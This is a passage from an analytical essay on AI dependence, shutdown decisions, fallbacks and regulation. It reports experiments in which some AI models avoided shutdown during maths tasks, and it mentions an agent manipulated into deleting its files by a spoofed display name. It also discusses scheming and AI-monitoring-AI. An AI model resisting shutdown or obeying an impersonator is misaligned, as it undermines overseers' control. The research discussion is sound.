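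The formula also supports an objection to the whole argument, which is that dependence should almost never stop people from shutting down a system that might kill everyone. If L is human extinction, the probability needed to justify a shutdown is tiny even when the shutdown would be terrible. If we count only people alive today, a shutdown that killed a million people would be justified if it removed a risk of extinction above about 1 in 8,000.

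The million deaths from a shutdown would be close to certain, and the public would blame whoever ordered it. The risk of extinction would be a disputed estimate, and if the shutdown worked, nobody would ever know whether it had been necessary. A leader could therefore agree that extinction would be worse than a million deaths and still wait for better evidence.

### What the threshold leaves out

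The formula treats a shutdown as all or nothing. Suppose L is 1,000, the probability of the loss is 20% and a full shutdown costs 400. Leaving everything on has an expected loss of 200, so a full shutdown is worse. But if switching off the most dangerous functions costs 50 and removes 60% of the risk, the expected total is 130 (50 plus a remaining expected loss of 80), which is lower than for either of the other options.

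The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, lists six activities that a "pause" could cover, including training bigger models, expanding the use of AI and continuing to serve existing models. Only halting the last of these would take away something that users already rely on. A halt to training would be expensive for developers, but a hospital could keep using the AI systems it already had. Dependence is therefore a much stronger argument against withdrawing AI than against slowing its development.

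Delay can also make a test of the system less useful. Suppose the probability that the system is dangerous is 30% and C is 400, so shutting it down would still cause a larger expected loss than leaving it on. A test will show for certain whether it is dangerous. If the result arrives in time, people shut the system down and lose 400 only if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 120 instead of 300. If a dangerous system has an even chance of causing the loss before the result arrives, the expected loss is 210. If C also rises to 900 while people wait, the expected loss is 285, only 15 less than without the test.

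People who agree on C and L may still disagree about p. If a company's engineers put p at 50% and its managers put it at 20%, both groups would favour a shutdown that cost 100, but only the engineers would favour one that cost 400. A low exit cost lets people act together without first agreeing on p, which is useful for AI risk because experts' estimates of it differ widely.

Finally, the formula assumes that whoever decides also bears the loss. A company that would lose 400 by shutting a system down but bear only 300 of the harm from running it has no financial reason to shut it down, even if the harm is certain. The Post Office similarly kept Horizon running while sub-postmasters paid for many of its errors.

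### Do people ignore warnings about systems they need?

The formula describes how much people should tolerate if they weigh the costs sensibly, but they may tolerate more. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which uses a method from safety engineering, lists dependence among the reasons people might refuse to restrict an AI system even when they see the need. A shutdown could cost a company revenue or disrupt an essential service, and powerful investors might oppose it. Managers who had staked money and reputation on the system might be unwilling to admit that it had a problem.

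Disruption to an essential service harms the public, so it belongs in C. Damage to a manager's reputation does not belong in C, but it can influence the decision to shut down just as much. People may therefore keep a system running long after shutting it down would be better for society.

Recent events give some reason for optimism. The Pentagon gave up Claude in the middle of a war, and the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release because of a possible weakness in the safeguards. But good substitutes existed in both cases, so neither shows what governments do when a system is very hard to give up. The Post Office's long delay in replacing Horizon comes closer to showing that.

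The 2026 essay on how AI could go wrong by 2030 says that warning signs would probably appear if AI systems were becoming able to take control, but that it is less certain governments would respond. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to deal with climate change, and the danger from AI may be more like climate change, with harm that is spread out and politically disputed.

### Would AI systems resist being shut down?

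Much of the research on shutdown is about whether AI systems would try to prevent it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the usual reasons for expecting them to need more support.

The best-known reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown is that almost any goal gives a system a motive to stay on, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, and that one of them could be to respect what people want. Anyone arguing that AI poses an existential risk also has to show that systems would resist shutdown when staying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would make many goals impossible to achieve, so a system with one of those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown.

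The experiments are also limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

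Researchers at Google DeepMind later stopped the behaviour in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear, but that a harmless maths test is weak evidence of what a system would do in a catastrophe. The three models that resisted all date from 2025, and the results may not apply to newer ones.

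Thorstad also disputes two mathematical results that predict AI systems will resist shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's result assumes, in effect, that training has no influence on how a system behaves in situations it has never encountered. Thorstad writes that, by this reasoning, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still steal an albino one. Elliott Thornley's result concerns a system's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad points out that the request could change those preferences, much as his dog prefers to keep what it has found but drops it when told to.

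These criticisms weaken any argument that relies on AI resisting people, including much of Christiano's. They weaken the argument from dependence less, because even a system that obeys every order to stop can do harm until someone gives the order. It might make errors that nobody has noticed, pursue a badly chosen goal or serve an owner who misuses it.

The 2026 essay also doubts that harmful systems would be as hard to deal with as many people fear. It argues that current models fail in ways related to their task, such as following an instruction too literally, and do not secretly pursue their own goals. People could therefore use one model to monitor another without worrying that the two would conspire. The essay accepts that such failures could still do great harm in high-stakes work, and that more capable systems might scheme. Monitoring AI with AI also adds to dependence, because a fault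 that forced people to withdraw both models would also take away the monitor.

### Danger without resistance

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly simple if the AI is confined to data centres. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that switching off a system does not reverse what people and other software have already done with its outputs. A hospital that stops using a faulty AI system, for example, still has patients who received the wrong treatment.

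A system could also cause a disaster by stopping when people need it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a proposal to give an AI system the main goal of being switched off and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system's developers would put the off switch where only a dangerously capable system could reach it. A less capable system would be unable to reach the switch, so it would do its work, while a dangerous one would switch itself off.

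In Conitzer's example of what could go wrong, a very powerful system fails to reach the switch and helps people with many things. They come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. One day it works out how to reach the switch, and it stops. The resulting disaster comes entirely from people's need for the system, which has not resisted anyone and has done what its developers asked.

Conitzer thinks this might happen if reaching the switch takes a long time, so he recommends obstacles that a system overcomes either immediately or never. People might also be able to return to an earlier, slightly less capable system if the sudden stop has not done too much damage. But if the system reached the switch because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, earlier systems might be able to reach it too, and the fallback would then fail for the same reason.

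After such a stop, people might turn the system back on and make the switch harder to reach. Conitzer warns that doing this without first studying what had happened would make the switch pointless. People who could not manage without the system would be most tempted to do it.

This design is only a proposal, but AI systems can stop for more ordinary reasons, such as a bankruptcy, a legal order or a faulty update. An order like the one that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would do far more harm to people who had relied on a model for ten years and had no alternative ready.

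### Would the harm be irreversible?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Past wars, famines and epidemics killed a great many people but caused none of these outcomes. Anyone who predicts that AI will cause one must therefore explain both how the disaster would begin and why people would not recover from it.

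If dependence is the only problem, recovery often looks possible. People can relearn lost skills, and even in Park and colleagues' pessimistic model they relearn them much faster than the paper claims. Living conditions also vary, so a failure that paralysed a large city might barely affect a village that still grew most of its own food.

People can recover from a disaster only if they survive for as long as recovery takes. If a city has food for a week and needs six months to learn to organise deliveries without AI, the food will run out long before its inhabitants learn how. Dependence can thus make a disaster harder to recover from as well as more likely, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 1% chance of being permanent if it does. The risk of a permanent catastrophe is then 0.1%. If dependence doubles both figures, that risk rises to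 0.4%.

Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues each give a reason beyond dependence alone to expect the loss of control to be permanent. In Christiano's scenario, the AI systems that survive the collapse stop people from regaining control. In gradual disempowerment, people may know how to run things themselves but no longer have the money or political power to do it. Without one of these obstacles, dependence could still lead to a disaster that kills very many people, but it is a much weaker reason to expect extinction. Even in Forster's story, some people living on the surface survive when the Machine stops.

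## What keeps it possible to leave?

An institution can leave an AI system if it still has another way to do its most important work. Keeping that fallback costs money every year, and in most years nobody uses it. The best evidence that it can be worth the expense comes from technologies older than today's AI.

### Two fallbacks that predate AI

On 23 December 2015 hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off the power. E&E News reports that nearly 250,000 homes and businesses lost power. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were off for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the security training company SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing body, E-ISAC. The hackers also erased some of the software that operators needed to restart the system remotely.

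Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and the power was back within six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators also disconnected infected computers from the grid. The computer systems took months to recover fully, according to course notes on industrial security from LMU (2026), so the companies had to manage without some of them long after the power returned.

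This fallback needed staff who knew the substations and could reach them, and breakers they could operate by hand. It was also partly luck, since the companies probably hadn't kept the old controls as a defence against hackers, and the hackers had left the breakers in working order. A more modern company, with fully automatic substations and fewer field staff, might have taken much longer to recover.

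The US Navy gave up a fallback and later had to rebuild it. The fallback was celestial navigation, which is working out a ship's position from the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. After satellite navigation (GPS) took over, the Naval Academy cut back its teaching of celestial navigation in 1998, and by 2006 the Navy had ended its training. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

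Celestial navigation needed only cheap equipment, namely a sextant to measure angles, an accurate clock and an almanac. People outside the Navy also still knew the method, because international rules required officers on merchant ships to learn it. Practice was harder to provide. The Academy's new lessons took only about three hours, enough to explain the method but not to make someone good at it on a moving deck. Even a skilled navigator needs a clear sky and gets a position accurate to a mile or two, which is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for aiming a missile. The Navy's example shows that an institution can bring a skill back, but the Navy has not had to fight a major war without GPS, so it is unclear how well the skill would work in an emergency.

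Both fallbacks were independent of the system they replaced. The Ukrainian crews could close a breaker without a computer network, and a sextant works without satellites. An institution that keeps a second AI model in reserve has a much less independent fallback.

### AI in American infrastructure

The more of a power company's work AI has taken over, the harder it would be for the company to recover from an AI failure the way Ukraine's did from the cyberattack. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect it to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in during a failure or go back to an older method afterwards.

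AI also depends on the infrastructure that uses it, because it needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator relies on a remote AI model to plan how to restart the grid after a blackout. The data centre may have its own generators, but if the blackout cuts the connection to it, the operator loses the model just when it is most useful.

Pendleton and colleagues also worry about concentration, because investment in AI is going to a handful of companies. In January 2024 they warned about how much of daily life depends on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since confirmed the risk. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The consequences of a failure also depend on where the AI is used. A faulty model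 at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a water company could leave people without water.

They mainly recommend that federal and state governments, as well as companies, act now, using what engineers and regulators have learned from putting other advanced technologies into critical systems. They argue that changing course later could be impractical or too expensive, whereas the money now going into AI can pay for making it more resilient. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before its problems are known. A fallback is a good early precaution because it helps with many kinds of failure, including unforeseen ones.

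It is hard to say how far this dependence has gone. New York's utility regulator voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Officials believed the technology was creating new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026). But the uses WXXI News lists are inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. A utility that lost AI for these tasks would work more slowly, but its customers would still have electricity.

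Industrial companies in Finland also seem to have kept people in charge. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* ("AI may not yet decide in industrial networks") that he knew of no Finnish industrial site where AI changed the network without human approval. He wants AI to present a plan for undoing each change before it makes the change. He also expects companies to relax the limits as the systems prove reliable, so a fallback that is good today could gradually weaken without any failure that would alert people.

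Neither the American warning nor the Finnish reassurance includes a count of how many vital functions depend on AI. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, asks the government in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring, although his company, Dragos, sells security for industrial systems. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and then called, in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, for American policy on AI security to make the ability to keep operating a central aim.

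People may also have to take over from AI in the most difficult conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI copes with uncertainty that its designers can describe statistically, but struggles when one failure sets off others or a crisis goes beyond its training. They would limit its autonomy according to how complex and risky the task is and how much harm a mistake could do. Staff who handle only easy cases by hand would be poorly prepared to take over in such a crisis.

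### What the law requires

Several laws in Europe deal with leaving or stopping a system. They differ in whom they cover and how much of each is in effect.

| Law | Who it covers | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Exit plans for technology services that support critical functions | Applies since January 2025 |
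| EU Data Act | Providers of cloud and similar services, and their customers | A right to switch provider and take data along | Applies since September 2025; ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to the financial system that the Treasury designates | Resilience tests, incident reports and plans for an orderly end to services | Rules in force since January 2025; no designations by January 2026 |
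| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

DORA comes closest to requiring a real fallback. A financial firm must be able to end a contract for a critical service without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, then write and test a plan for moving to them. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep serving it during a transition period. An insurer that had built its claims department around one AI model would have to identify a replacement, but that could be another AI model, so the insurer could comply without keeping anyone who can assess claims unaided. DORA does not cover hospitals or ambulance services.

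The Data Act makes it easier to switch providers. Customers have to give at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. These rules probably cover many AI services sold over the internet. They help a company take its records with it, but they don't ensure that a new model will respond to the company's instructions as the old one did. The right to the provider's help is also of little use if the provider has gone bankrupt or a government has ordered it to stop serving the customer.

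The British regime puts the duties on suppliers instead of their customers, so regulators can examine a supplier directly. This makes sense when hundreds of firms rely on the same one. But the duties begin only when the Treasury designates a company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not having designated any, and urged it to designate the important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

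Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the person overseeing a system a way to interrupt it, such as a stop button, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not cover replacing the system. The EU postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

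### The right to stop a system and the ability to do without it

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping a technology takes more than a stop button. The law also has to settle who may use the button, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. The AI Act requires the button but barely covers these questions or when a stopped system may restart. A separate article of the Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, but Perez finds the same gaps there. In the United States, no AI-specific law gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

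Even the simplest way of stopping a machine can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later. Other systems are harder to stop safely. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in the right order. Stopping one train affects others on the line.

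AI agents can be hard to stop because their work may be spread across several models, cloud services and accounts, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. Perez recommends controls that an agent cannot alter, such as cancelling the passwords and digital keys it uses. Agents can also be too easy to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

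Perez had two AI models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly clear legal authority in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical in cases involving vehicles and robots. The database collects reported harms, so it probably misses many systems that people stopped in time, and the 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail. Perez also found that only seven of 40 laws, policies and other AI governance documents contained binding rules on stopping.

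Better rules would help but would not solve the problem of dependence. Suppose a hospital manager has clear authority to stop a faulty diagnostic system, good evidence of the fault and a working switch. She could stop it within a minute, but the next morning the same number of patients would still need a diagnosis, and what happened to them would depend on whether doctors could do the work without the system. If they couldn't, she might reasonably leave it on.

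Perez's proposal includes fallbacks that do not rely on AI, as part of a second layer of protection in case a stop fails. They matter just as much when a stop succeeds. A fallback also makes a shutdown less disruptive, so people can act on weaker evidence of danger. A regulator that requires a stop button should therefore also ask what the organisation would do in the hours after pressing it.

Without that question, a right to stop could give false comfort. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight. Green concluded that the policies made the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform. A stop button would have much the same effect in a hospital that cannot work without the system.

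### Using several providers or an open-weight model

A second provider is probably the quickest fallback to arrange. It preserves access to AI if the first provider raises its price, goes bankrupt or withdraws a model. Most of the extra work is testing, which staff have to do for both models and repeat after each update. In the 2026 withdrawals, customers who already used several providers expected less trouble from losing one, which is some evidence that this works.

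The main weakness of keeping two AI providers is that both can fail together. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, an institution that can use either will be without AI for less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from failures at a cloud company they both use, the figure rises to about nine and a half hours. That is still far less than 88, but almost all the remaining risk comes from the cloud company, so adding a third provider that also uses it would hardly help.

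Different models can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model therefore protects better against an outage than against a bad judgement that both models share.

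An open-weight model on the institution's own computers is a fallback that no provider can withdraw and that works without an internet connection. The institution can run it more cheaply by using it only for vital functions. A hospital, for example, might need the model to summarise urgent patients' records but not to draft letters.

Keeping such a model ready for use is harder than storing it. Suppose a hospital downloads one in 2026 and puts it on a spare server. By 2029 the hospital has changed its records software, its daily work relies on features that the old model lacks, and the engineer who set it up has left. The model still runs as it did, but the hospital can no longer easily switch to it. To prevent this, the hospital would have to use the model for some real work every week. It would also need another fallback in case someone found a serious fault in the model, because the hospital's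 copy would have the same fault.

### Keeping people in practice

Working without AI at regular intervals preserves people's ability to do the work themselves, which is the only fallback that doesn't depend on any model. A hospital could have its doctors read every tenth scan unaided, or switch the software off for one shift a week. This would maintain their skills and show how accurate they are without AI, which the hospital needs to know before it can judge how much harm losing the AI would do. In Park and colleagues' model, compulsory practice slows the loss of skill, but people stay reasonably capable only if they practice a lot. Nobody yet knows how much practice real doctors or dispatchers would need.

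If AI helps a doctor find more tumours, patients may get worse care when she reads their scans without it to keep in practice. A hospital can reduce this risk by having the software check the scans afterwards, so that she still has to search for herself but the patient benefits from both readings. Simulated cases are safer still, although staff may take them less seriously.

Practice is also expensive for a company whose competitors do without it. Suppose an insurer would pay £300,000 a year to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand. Each year there is a 5% chance that it will lose its AI system for a month, which would cost it £4 million without the staff and £1 million with them. The staff therefore save the insurer an average of £150,000 a year, which is less than they cost. If they would also spare its customers £5 million in losses from late payments during that month,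 they save the customers an average of £250,000 a year. The combined saving is £400,000 a year, which is more than the staff cost.

The insurer is also unlikely to learn from experience, because it has about a 77% chance of getting through five years without losing the system. If it does, it will have saved £1.5 million compared with a more careful rival, and its managers will look efficient. A rule that applies to all insurers would remove the careful rival's disadvantage, except against foreign companies it doesn't cover. The regulator would then have to check that the staff can do the work, because a fallback that exists only in a document is much cheaper than a real one.

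### Measuring how long an institution can manage

The best way to check whether an organization can manage without an AI system is to withdraw the system on purpose. Some technology companies already do this with ordinary software. More than a decade ago Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to design services that survive the loss of a server. Netflix is testing whether other machines can take over, but a hospital would also have to test whether people can do the system's work.

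A drill could measure dependence by how long an institution can keep its vital functions going, at an acceptable standard, without the AI system. Suppose a hospital has to read 100 scans a day, and its doctors read 80 a day in a drill without AI. The backlog would grow by 20 scans a day. If the hospital considers a backlog of more than 300 scans dangerous, it can manage for 15 days. If tired doctors slow down to 70 scans a day after the first week, it can manage for about 12.

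The hospital should then compare this figure with the time it would need to get the system back or replace it. If that would take 30 days, the hospital has a serious gap. Training doctors to sustain 90 scans a day would close the gap, because the backlog would grow by only 10 scans a day. The hospital could also separate urgent scans from the rest. If only 60 scans a day are urgent, its doctors could read all of those for as long as necessary, and the limit would be how long the other patients could safely wait.

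British financial regulators already use a related idea. Since March 2025, banks and insurers have had to show that they can keep disruption to their important services within an "impact tolerance", the most disruption that they and their customers could tolerate. The measure proposed here mainly adds drills that withdraw AI from real work and record what the staff can do without it. No study has yet tested whether hospitals or companies that score well in such drills cope better when they lose an AI system.

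Before the drill, a hospital should decide what results count as acceptable, so that managers can't lower the standard after a bad one. It should hold the drill on an ordinary day with the staff on duty, not its best doctors. It also has to switch off everything that could fail together, such as two AI models that run on the same cloud service. A sensible first drill would cover one department for one shift, with someone ready to switch the systems back on if a patient was at risk.

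A short drill can't show how people would cope after several weeks. In October 2020 a ransomware attack took the University of Vermont Medical Center's electronic records offline for about four weeks, and staff had to work on paper. An afternoon's drill would have exposed missing forms and forgotten passwords but shown little about exhaustion. Estimates for periods much longer than the drill therefore need a wide margin of error, and the hospital should repeat the drill after large changes in its staff or software.

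The measure shows how much help an institution will need from the provider to leave a system permanently. The Pentagon took just over seven months to replace Claude and could keep using it in the meantime. An institution that can manage alone for only two weeks would need the old system for nearly all of a seven-month replacement. A transition period in its contract would help, unless the provider was bankrupt or under a legal order to stop service. If each year's drill shows that the institution can manage alone for less time, while replacing the system takes longer, leaving is becoming harder even if the system has never failed.
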